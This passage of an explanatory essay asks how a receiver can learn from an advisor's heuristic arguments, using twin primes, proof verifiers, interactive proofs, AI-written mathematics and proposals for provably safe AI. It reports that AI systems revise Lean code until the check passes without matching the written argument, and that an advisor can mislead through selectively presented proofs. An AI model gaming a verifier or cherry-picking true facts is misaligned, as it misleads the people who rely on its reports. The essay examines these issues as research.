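# Can a receiver safely learn from an advisor's heuristic arguments?

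## The problem: advice that falls short of proof

A heuristic argument supports a best guess about a claim but does not guarantee it. Most expert advice has this form. A doctor reading a scan or a mathematician assessing an open conjecture can give good reasons for an opinion and still be wrong. The person who asked usually lacks the training or time to check the reasoning, and has to decide how much it should change their mind.

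The advisor can reason further than the receiver and supplies arguments or estimates. The receiver must then decide what to believe. Either can be a person or a computer program.

Suppose a couple want to buy an old house and ask a surveyor whether the roof will last ten more years. She finds the slates sound and the nails only lightly rusted, remembers that similar roofs in the street have mostly held, and puts the chance at 90 percent. The couple cannot tell a good slate from a bad one, so they have only her reasons and her estimate to go on.

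Suppose a student asks a number theorist whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 5 and 7. Nobody has proved that there are. The number theorist answers that there almost certainly are, and gives a half-page argument. The student can follow every line but cannot judge whether something is missing.

Both answers are defeasible, meaning that a consideration nobody has noticed yet could overturn them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, gives a mathematical treatment of such reasoning. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022), a short commentary on that work, describes heuristic arguments as similar to proofs except that a counterargument can overturn the conclusion. With a proof, the receiver also has much less need to trust the advisor, because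 a proof verifier (a program that checks whether a purported proof establishes a statement) can check it, whoever wrote it. Mathematicians could therefore vouch, in November 2026, for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the primes, that ran to about 17 million lines of code. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, no human could reasonably check every step by hand. No comparable program exists for checking the surveyor's reasons or the number theorist's half page.

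The surveyor did attach a probability to her opinion, and such estimates can be tested for calibration. They are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. For example, of all the roofs she gives a 90 percent chance of lasting, about nine in ten should last. We can't tell from one roof whether she is calibrated. A probability taken directly from a heuristic argument is not guaranteed to be calibrated, as the twin primes show.

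### Estimating the number of twin primes

Christiano and colleagues take the example from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. It starts from the theorem that a number picked at random near a large number N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10,000, the chance is about one in nine.

A twin prime pair needs x and x + 2 to be prime together, and the exact chance of that is extraordinarily hard to calculate. So the argument brings in a default, the presumption of independence: treat two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a relation. For two events A and B, it reads

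P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

If A is "x is prime" and B is "x + 2 is prime", the chance that both hold for a random x up to N is about 1/ln N × 1/ln N, or 1/ln²N. There are N choices of x, so the estimate is about N/ln²N twin prime pairs, which grows without limit as N grows. If one also presumes that different pairs are independent, the calculated probability that there are infinitely many is exactly 1.

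The argument for presuming independence is thin but hard to refute. Someone who has to give a number, and knows nothing about how two events are related, has no more reason to guess that they go together than that they exclude each other. One can refuse to give a number, but that means having no view about twin primes until there is a proof.

The presumption of independence is only a starting point, and here it needs correcting. A large number is prime only if no smaller prime divides it, so checking divisibility by each small prime may reveal a relation between x and x + 2. If x is odd then so is x + 2, so both are odd half of the time, where independence would predict a quarter. This doubles the estimate. The prime 3 lowers it. Of any three consecutive values of x, one is a multiple of 3 and another makes x + 2 a multiple of 3, so neither number is divisible by 3 one third of the time,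 where independence would predict four ninths. The arithmetic for the smallest primes is as follows.

| Prime | True chance that it divides neither x nor x + 2 | Chance under independence | Correction | Running multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | × 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | × 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | × 0.94 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | × 0.97 | 1.37 |
| all primes | | | | 1.32 |

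Together, the known corrections raise N/ln²N by about 30 percent. In the 1920s, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood in effect conjectured that no further correction matters for large N, and Christiano and colleagues note that the counts so far appear to agree.

Those counts are also evidence, but of a different kind. Plus Magazine's *elusive twins* calls the evidence for infinitely many twin primes overwhelming and "most of it statistical". Counting many pairs may lead someone to infer that they will keep appearing, but it doesn't explain why they should. The heuristic argument gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the counts.

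The same reasoning fails for pairs (x, x + 1). If each number is prime with probability about 1/ln N, independence gives about N/ln²N pairs, and the probability of infinitely many is again 1. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. In a table like the one above, the correction for the prime 2 would be zero, making the whole estimate zero. Without that correction, the argument has the same form as the one for (x, x + 2) and gives the same probability, so a receiver who read "probability 1" as a calibrated statement would accept both.

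A proof would have to exclude every such relation, including those nobody has thought of, which is why it takes so much more work. Alphonse de Polignac posed the twin prime conjecture in its current form in 1849, according to Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019). The conjecture requires a gap of 2, but mathematicians have so far proved results only for larger gaps. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap below 70 million occurs between primes infinitely often, and by 2014 others had lowered the bound to 246, where it stayed for twelve years. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 in the summer of 2026, researchers at the company Axiom Math built on her ideas to reach 212, and OpenAI reached 186 with its model GPT-6 Astra.

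Mathematicians have had more success proving upper bounds. Viggo Brun's 1919 work gave an upper bound on the number of twin primes up to N. As stated in Lean's *Brun's theorem (convergence of the twin-prime reciprocal sum)*, the bound is a constant times N(ln ln N)²/ln²N, which exceeds the heuristic estimate only by a factor that grows very slowly. So twin primes cannot be vastly more common than the half-page argument suggests, but no one has proved that there are infinitely many.

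### Chance, oversight and selection

A receiver who adopts an advisor's belief can end up wrong by chance, because nobody noticed a relevant consideration, or because of what the advisor chose to pass on.

Chance is the mildest problem. The uncorrected estimate predicts roughly one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and Christiano and colleagues remark that nobody should be too surprised to find none, or several. The range contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. With the 30 percent correction, the expected number is about 1.6, and the chance of four or more is about 7 percent. That is a little unlikely, but it is no reason to doubt the method. Similarly, the surveyor can be right about the roof even if a freak storm later takes it off.

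The failure for (x, x + 1) came from overlooking evenness, which almost anyone would notice. The error is harder to spot for the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence leads one to expect infinitely many solutions, but very sparse ones: about one with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000, and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. If the estimate were right, that would happen about 5 percent of the time, so a receiver could reasonably put it down to bad luck. In fact, careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise from smaller ones by a fixed algebraic formula, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. Anyone who learns this has to revise the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

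The same method again predicts infinitely many very sparse solutions for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, and this time it was right. Leonhard Euler had conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and nobody found one until 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. A receiver shown both estimates in, say, 1900, without knowing the formula for cubes, could not have told from the arguments which one would fail.

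Christiano and colleagues say that heuristics of this kind usually get such cases right, and that the cubes are exceptional. They also sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that for more than three quarters of the conjectures, they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them. They warn against taking that figure too seriously. The warning is fair, because they were judging arguments they would have made themselves, and without a formal standard nobody can say how often an equally convincing argument could be found for a false claim.

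An advisor can mislead a receiver without saying anything false by cherry-picking, which means choosing which arguments to present according to the direction in which they push the receiver. In the table of corrections, a number theorist who wants the student to think twin primes are more common than they are can explain the doubling that comes from the prime 2 and stop there. The student then estimates 2N/ln²N, about 50% more than the best estimate. A colleague who wants the student to think they are rarer can explain the effect of 3, 5, 7 and all the later primes but leave out 2, and the student ends up with half the best estimate. In the house example, a surveyor paid by the seller could similarly describe the slates in detail and not mention the rafters.

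A heuristic probability measures only chance. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that it leaves out the prospect of a new consideration, so an estimate of 100 percent can later become zero without any error in the calculation. It also leaves out selection, since the calculation starts from the arguments in hand regardless of how they got there. The surveyor's 90 percent may be more reliable if she has watched many of her forecasts come true or fail and has adjusted for what she tends to miss. But that extra assurance comes from her record, not from the reasons she gave the couple.

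### Two senses of "safe"

Advice is safe on average if the receiver can expect to be more accurate by listening to it than by ignoring it. It is safe against an adversary if the harm from listening stays within a known bound no matter what the advisor says. Advice can easily be safe on average without being safe against an adversary.

A small example from Christiano and colleagues shows the difference once one works out the averages. Three numbers A, B and C are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the receiver wants to know their sum. Without advice, the best guess is 0. The sum is 3 or −3 in two of the eight possible cases and 1 or −1 in the other six, so the guess is off by 1.5 on average.

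Suppose an advisor picks one of the three at random and proves its value to the receiver. If the proof shows that A = +1, the receiver moves the estimate to 1. The true sum is then 3 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and −1 with probability 1/4, so the estimate misses by 2 half the time and is exact otherwise. The expected error is now 1, a third less than before the proof. A valid proof can still make the estimate worse in a particular case: when B and C are both −1, the error rises from 1 to 2. Such losses are due to chance, and over many rounds the gains outweigh them.

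Suppose the receiver stays the same, but the advisor now sees all three numbers and wants the estimate to be bad. In the six cases where the signs are mixed, she proves the value of the odd one out, which raises the receiver's error from 1 to 2. In the two cases where all three signs agree, any proof would help the receiver, so she says nothing and the error stays at 3. The average error is now 2.25, so the receiver would have done better to ignore her, even though she proved everything she said.

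With three numbers, the advisor can add at most 1 to the error. With a hundred, she can add much more. If fifty are +1 and fifty are −1, the sum is 0, which the receiver would have guessed alone. But if the advisor proves only the values of the fifty that are +1, the receiver estimates 50. An advisor who revealed fifty of a hundred such numbers at random would reduce the typical error from about 10 to about 7. Longer sums allow larger errors, so no bound that the receiver fixes in advance will hold for all of them.

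A receiver that ignores all advice is sure to be safe from an adversary, but it also gains nothing. In the three-number example, its error stays at 1.5, when an honest advisor could have reduced it to 1.

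## What a checked proof guarantees, and what it leaves open

The student who asked about twin primes could follow the number theorist's half-page argument but could not tell whether something was missing. If the number theorist had sent a formal proof instead, the student could have checked it with a program and relied on the result without knowing any number theory.

### How a proof verifier works

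A formal proof is a list of steps in a language precise enough for a program to read. Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. Christiano and colleagues describe a proof verifier as an efficient program that takes a statement and a purported proof, then checks the steps. If every step obeys the rules, the verifier returns "proved" when the last step is the statement and "disproved" when it is the statement's negation. In all other cases it returns "unknown".

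*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of a true claim with a bad proof. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof says that this expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative. But (x − 1)(x + 1)² expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, so a verifier would reject the step and answer "unknown". The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and both of its factors are non-negative when x is at least −1. With this in place of the bad step, the answer becomes "proved". So a receiver who gets the answer "unknown" learns only that this proof failed, not whether the claim is true.

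The check doesn't take the author's name as an input, so a swindler and a professor who submit the same text get the same verdict. If the axioms are true and the rules are sound, no text offered as proof of a false statement can pass, so the worst the swindler can do is waste the receiver's time. Being cleverer doesn't help him, because intelligence only helps in finding proofs that exist.

Proof is therefore the natural standard for advice from an untrusted source. A receiver is safe against an adversary if it changes its mind about a claim only after a verifier has accepted a proof of that exact claim. However, an advisor can still mislead a receiver that combines selected proved facts to estimate something else.

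The receiver still has to trust the verifier. Most of the recent AI-written proofs are in Lean, where a small core program checks every step, however the author found it. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add new axioms, so a careful receiver checks that the finished proof contains no "sorry" and no nonstandard axioms.

### Claims without a feasible proof

SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits, each a zero or a one. Suppose we want to know whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. A single such input would prove that the answer is yes, since anyone could run the function on it. But nobody knows a substantially better way to find one than to try inputs, and there are 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion inputs per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. If no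 such input exists, nobody knows how to prove that without trying every one.

Christiano and colleagues estimate in a few lines that the probability of at least one input working is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. They treat every output bit as a fair coin flip and different inputs as independent. A verifier would keep returning "unknown" for as long as anyone could wait.

Claims about large neural networks raise the same difficulty. Suppose a company says that its language model never explains how to make a nerve agent. If the model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand fragments. Nobody can test them all, so a proof would have to exploit the structure of the network, and no one has managed that for a large one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) proved safety properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft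 collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. It also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case as the network grows.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from a given set of axioms, if the axioms are consistent, cover ordinary arithmetic and can be listed by a program. In 2005 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a simple statement of this kind might be that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. For example, reversing 131,072, a power of 2, gives 270,131, which is not a power of 5. If the digits of large powers of 2 were random, the expected number of exceptions with ten or more digits would be less than a billionth. That is an excellent reason to believe the claim, but Dyson guessed, without being able to prove it,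 that the apparent randomness also makes a proof impossible because it leaves no pattern for a proof to use.

### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff extended the notion of proof in *The knowledge complexity of interactive proof systems* (1985). The advisor, called the prover, answers a verifier's questions instead of handing over a finished text. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier has limited computing power but can toss coins that the prover cannot see. The exchange is an interactive proof if an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement with high probability, and no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

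Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon supplied an example that needs almost no mathematics. Take two diagrams made of numbered points and lines between them. A prover can show that they are the same diagram with different numbering by listing which point corresponds to which. Proving that they differ is harder, and nobody knows a type of short written proof that works for every pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the two diagrams by a coin toss, renumber its points at random, and ask the prover which one it was. A sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly if the diagrams differ, but if they are the same, the renumbered diagram carries no information about the coin toss, so the prover is right half the time. A false claim that the diagrams differ therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

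The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, yet she ends up justifiably confident of something she couldn't have worked out herself. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, showed that an interactive proof exists for any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

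The difficulty lies in what the honest prover has to do. Suppose 300 switches control a lamp through some complicated logic, and the prover claims to know exactly how many of the 2³⁰⁰ settings turn it on. The verifier can test the claim in about 300 rounds:

1. The verifier rewrites the logic as a polynomial that equals 1 for settings that light the lamp and 0 for those that don't.
2. The prover sends a short formula for how the total depends on the first switch. The verifier checks that its values for "off" and "on" add up to the claimed total.
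3. The verifier replaces the first switch with a random number, and the prover has to justify the resulting value by sending a similar formula for the second switch. They carry on until no switches remain.
4. The verifier calculates the last value directly from the polynomial and compares it with the prover's.

A prover who began with a wrong total has to keep inventing answers to stay consistent, and the random numbers make it almost certain that the last answer is wrong. But unless the logic allows a shortcut, an honest prover has to add up some 10⁹⁰ terms just to send the first formula, which no actual advisor can do. A good argument that the lamp lights in about a third of the settings doesn't help the advisor here, because the protocol needs the exact sums.

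In *Delegating computation* (2008), Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum reduced the honest prover's work to only moderately more than running the computation itself, for a broad class of computations. This helps a receiver check that a rented computer ran a program correctly, but it doesn't help with SHA-256, where no feasible computation is known to settle the question.

### The statement proved and the statement meant

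A verifier checks the formal statement it receives. A person still has to judge whether that statement is the one the receiver cares about.

Suppose the student receives a verified proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes p and q that differ by at most 2, but the formal statement does not require p and q to be different. Every prime then forms a pair with itself, so Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is enough. If p and q had to be different, the statement would be equivalent to the twin prime conjecture, because 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. The verifier correctly answers "proved", but the student has learned nothing about twin primes.

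A dispute of this kind followed OpenAI's announcement on October 26, 2026 that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. Proving existence is part of one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI at first kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. After the committee released the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proved only "weak existence", which the official problem description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten excludes. A weak-existence proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit has the properties the problem asks for.

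Woit, who calls the whole affair a hype campaign, is only one critic, and a fierce one, but his objection doesn't depend on any error in the proof. The press release could overstate the result even if every line of the Lean code is correct, so settling the matter requires comparing the formal statement with the official description.

That comparison can be much shorter than reading a proof. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze, OpenAI published a 249-page document in August 2026 containing ten mathematical results, each with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. To check whether these proofs establish the right claims, a reader can leave the proofs to the machine and read only the formal statements. But each statement depends on definitions, and an error in one of them can change the meaning of a statement that looks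 right.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model, giving mathematicians both verified and unverified advice. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, computing effort equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

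OpenAI provided Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42 percent of the main results. The company acknowledges that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors, which it promises to fix quickly. It describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

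Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three on October 7 because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them. The other two depended on the same construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are a little over 2 percent of the total. That figure is a minimum, since it counts only problems found soon after the release, and a thorough review of a single paper can take months. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.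 Infobae reports that he is concerned about the majority of manuscripts, which have no Lean proof.

For those, mathematicians have to rely on reading and on their impression of the source. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, a mathematician at Monash University describes how a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. A Lean proof would at least have let an editor establish that the result was true before deciding whether the paper deserved the effort.

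However, a Lean proof does not guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean accepted, but the written proof was still wrong. Their explanation is that such systems keep revising their Lean text until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and that this test does not compare the reasoning with the original.

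They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most prominent result, a proof from September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different bounds on a term involving pressure and reach them by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

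A receiver who only wants to know whether solutions can break down can rely on the Lean proof, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate in her own work can't rely on the proof for that, because Lean has checked only the five-derivative version.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language, by a method that works for every text, is harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare a particular text with its formal version, as the three of them did, though they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

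### What mathematicians gain and risk from unproved work

Mathematicians had argued about how to treat unproved claims well before machines produced them. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn began the best-known exchange with *"Theoretical mathematics"* (1993), which compared speculative mathematics to theoretical physics, and proof to the experiments that check the theory. In their view, speculation is valuable because it suggests what to prove and where to look, but if nobody marks it as speculation, others build on results that may be false. Whoever announces a result first also tends to get the credit, which leaves little reward for proving it later, so a field can stall around a well-known claim that nobody can safely use. They proposed that authors label conjectural work clearly and that a large share of the credit go to those who prove it.

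One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about the geometry of three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that what mathematicians really want is to understand. Early in his career he had proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published them in a form few people could absorb. Others concluded that he was about to finish the subject, so they left it. For the later theorem, he spent his time on lectures and notes that taught people his way of thinking, and the field grew. He also thought that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and much less because anyone checks formal arguments.

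Later events supported Thurston in his own case. His theorem covered part of a broader conjecture, which guided research for two decades until Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003. But Thurston was an advisor with an exceptional record who spent years answering questions, and an unreadable manuscript provides neither a record nor answers. Jaffe and Quinn's concern about credit applies rather well to the OpenAI results that lack a Lean proof, since the company has already announced them and others now have to find out which are correct. Thurston's point applies even to results that Lean has verified. Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in October 2026 that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

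Unlike Thurston's readers, the couple with the old roof would need only a reliable yes or no, since they don't want to become surveyors.

### Demanding proofs from powerful AI systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would require such reliability of any AI system powerful enough to be dangerous. In *Provably safe systems* (2023) they argue that people will be unable to judge the reasons given by a machine much more intelligent than they are, but will still be able to run a proof verifier. They would therefore require developers to supply a proof that a system meets stated safety requirements before anyone runs it. An untrusted AI can do the hard work of finding the proof, since the verifier's result does not depend on who wrote the proof. Because it is hard to prove properties of large neural networks, they suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary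 program whose properties people can prove.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set out a more general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability, for instance that harm occurs in fewer than one in a million cases.

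An engineer could treat the roof in the same way. Her world model would be equations for the rafters and the loads on them, and her specification would be that no rafter breaks within ten years. She might then prove that the model meets this specification in any wind up to 150 kilometres per hour. This would be far better than a hunch, but the proof would apply only to the model. If the model leaves out woodworm, the real roof may fall in even though the proof is correct.

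Andrew Dickson's criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) centres on this point. He argues that proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world, and that the most worrying dangers from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies. Even with a good model, he argues, no one could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will advance quickly enough to help much with such methods before it becomes dangerous. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach needs neither a complete model of the world nor certainty about it. A model can cover a limited setting and allow for uncertainty, much as the engineer allows for any wind up to a limit instead of predicting the weather.

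Since then, finding formal proofs has become much easier. According to Mint, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. That weakens any objection that proofs would be too hard to produce. It does little to answer the rest of Dickson's case, because the equations for fluid flow already existed, whereas no one has written equations for how a chatbot's advice affects the person who follows it. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code and the argument over Yang–Mills arose even though mathematical terms have exact definitions. "Harm" has no exact definition, so a specification for an AI system leaves more room for the same kind of error.

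Allowing for uncertainty, as Ammann proposes, protects only against possibilities the modeller thought of. The engineer can allow for stronger winds or weaker timber, but no verifier can check whether she has forgotten something. To find out, she would have to ask someone who knows old roofs, whose answer would be a heuristic argument.

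## How an argument is turned into an estimate

If someone who knows old roofs warns the engineer about woodworm, a proof verifier cannot use the warning, because it is not a proof. Christiano and colleagues propose a more general program, the heuristic estimator, which would return a number where a verifier returns "unknown". It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. For a statement, the quantity is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the best guess is a probability. The quantity needs an exact mathematical definition, so the proposal covers questions about twin primes, but it would cover the woodworm only if somebody first wrote a mathematical model of the roof.

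*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating a sum of twenty digits, where each is the sixth digit after the decimal point in the square root of a whole number from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess is 4.5 per digit and 90 in total. Suppose an advisor then proves that √101 begins 10.049875, so its digit is 5. The estimate rises to 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

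The estimator does not look for arguments itself, so its guesses are only as good as the arguments people supply. It must give an answer, like the 90 above, even when it has no arguments. It must also accept several arguments at once, because a later one can overturn an earlier one. If Alice gives a reason to believe a claim and Bob gives a reason to doubt it, the estimate should reflect both. A proof verifier never has to combine arguments this way, since one valid proof settles the question.

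### Six requirements

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. The digits provide an example of each.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number. | The estimate of 7 is 7. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. | Twenty digits at 4.5 each give 90. |
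| Respect for proofs | A proof that X is at least 0 can serve as an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it. | After a proof that a digit is at least 5, its estimate is never below 5. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone. | The sixth digit of √500 changes nothing. |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference. | Two copies of the proof about √101 count once. |
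| Presumption of independence | If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y. | The product of two unknown digits is estimated at 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. |

Two of these six properties are still informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six, and did not claim that the six would be enough.

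An estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and always guesses the midpoint can give inconsistent estimates. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The product AB is then also 0 or 1, so the estimator guesses 1/2, although the presumption of independence would give 1/4. It also guesses 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products must equal 1 and the rest 0, so they add up to 1, but the four estimates add up to 2.

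A good estimator also has to accept sound arguments without accepting spurious ones. Nobody has a definition of "spurious", so Christiano and colleagues suggest testing candidate estimators on questions where a large revision would be a major discovery. One example is the number of twin primes. Some formal version of the known argument should bring the estimate close to the accepted value, and further arguments, even ones picked by an adversary, should not move it far from there. A programmer could pass any published test by storing the answers in the program, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large set of test questions private.

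### A circuit with three inputs

Logical circuits have been proposed as a simple place to start. A circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and combines them through gates, each of which computes a new 0 or 1 from two earlier values. The task is to estimate the chance that the final output is 1 when each input is a fair coin flip.

The simplest method is to presume that the two values entering each gate are independent. Christiano and colleagues give a three-input example where this method produces an estimate of 30/64, or about 47 percent, but the true probability is 2/8, or 25 percent. One circuit with this estimate and this true probability has inputs x, y and z and the following gates.

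| Gate | Equals 1 when | Estimate | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | at least one of x and y is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Q | at least one of y and z is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| R | exactly one of x and z is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S | P and R are both 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| T | Q and R are both 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | exactly one of S and T is 1 | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The estimates are correct until the last gate. If S and T were independent, the chance that S is 1 and T is 0 would be 3/8 × 5/8, and the reverse would be equally likely, for a total of 30/64. But S and T both depend on R, and both are 0 whenever R is 0. They are both 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, or 16/64, whereas independence would predict 9/64.

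An argument that includes this relation is enough to correct the estimate. The chance that exactly one of S and T is 1 equals 3/8 + 3/8 minus twice the chance that both are. If we change the chance that both are 1 from 9/64 to 2/8, we get 2/8, the true value. With three inputs we could have tried all eight cases, but a circuit with 256 inputs has too many cases to try, and a well-chosen relation may be the only practical way to improve the guess.

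### An argument as a list of correlations

Christiano and colleagues turn this into a general method for circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers. The inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, and the method estimates the circuit's average output.

If the program tracks only the average of each intermediate value, it computes the averages of sums exactly but estimates the averages of products badly. For an input z, it estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true average is 1. To do better, it also has to track covariances. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The average of their product is exactly the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance of z with itself is its variance, 1, so the estimate for z × z becomes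 0 + 1 = 1.

A circuit with a million gates has about 500 billion pairs of values, and most of their covariances may hardly matter. In sparse covariance propagation, an argument is therefore a list of pairs worth tracking. The program works through the circuit gate by gate, calculates the covariances of the listed pairs, and treats all others as zero. If two advisors supply lists, the program uses every pair on either list, so repetition and order don't affect the result.

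The advisor only chooses which pairs the program looks at. The program calculates the size of each covariance itself, so she can mislead the receiver only by what she puts on the list and what she leaves off.

Tracking only pairs of quantities can miss relations among three or more. Let X and Y be two coin flips, scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let Z be their product. All three covariances are zero, so a program that tracks only pairs estimates the average of XYZ as 0, but XYZ is always 1. Cumulant propagation extends the method to such cases. A cumulant measures the part of a relation among several quantities that does not follow from relations among fewer of them. The first cumulant is the average, the second is the covariance, and the third measures three-way relations like the one among X, Y and Z. The method again treats a cumulant as zero by default unless someone has pointed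 it out.

### How the method can estimate a square as negative

Suppose X, Y and Z are the differences between today's temperature and the usual temperature in three towns along a road. Each has average 0 and variance 1. Neighbouring towns have similar weather, so X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. We aren't given the covariance of X and Z. We want to estimate the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², which measures how far the middle town's value is from the average of the other two.

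Multiplying out the square gives

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 × Cov(X, Z).

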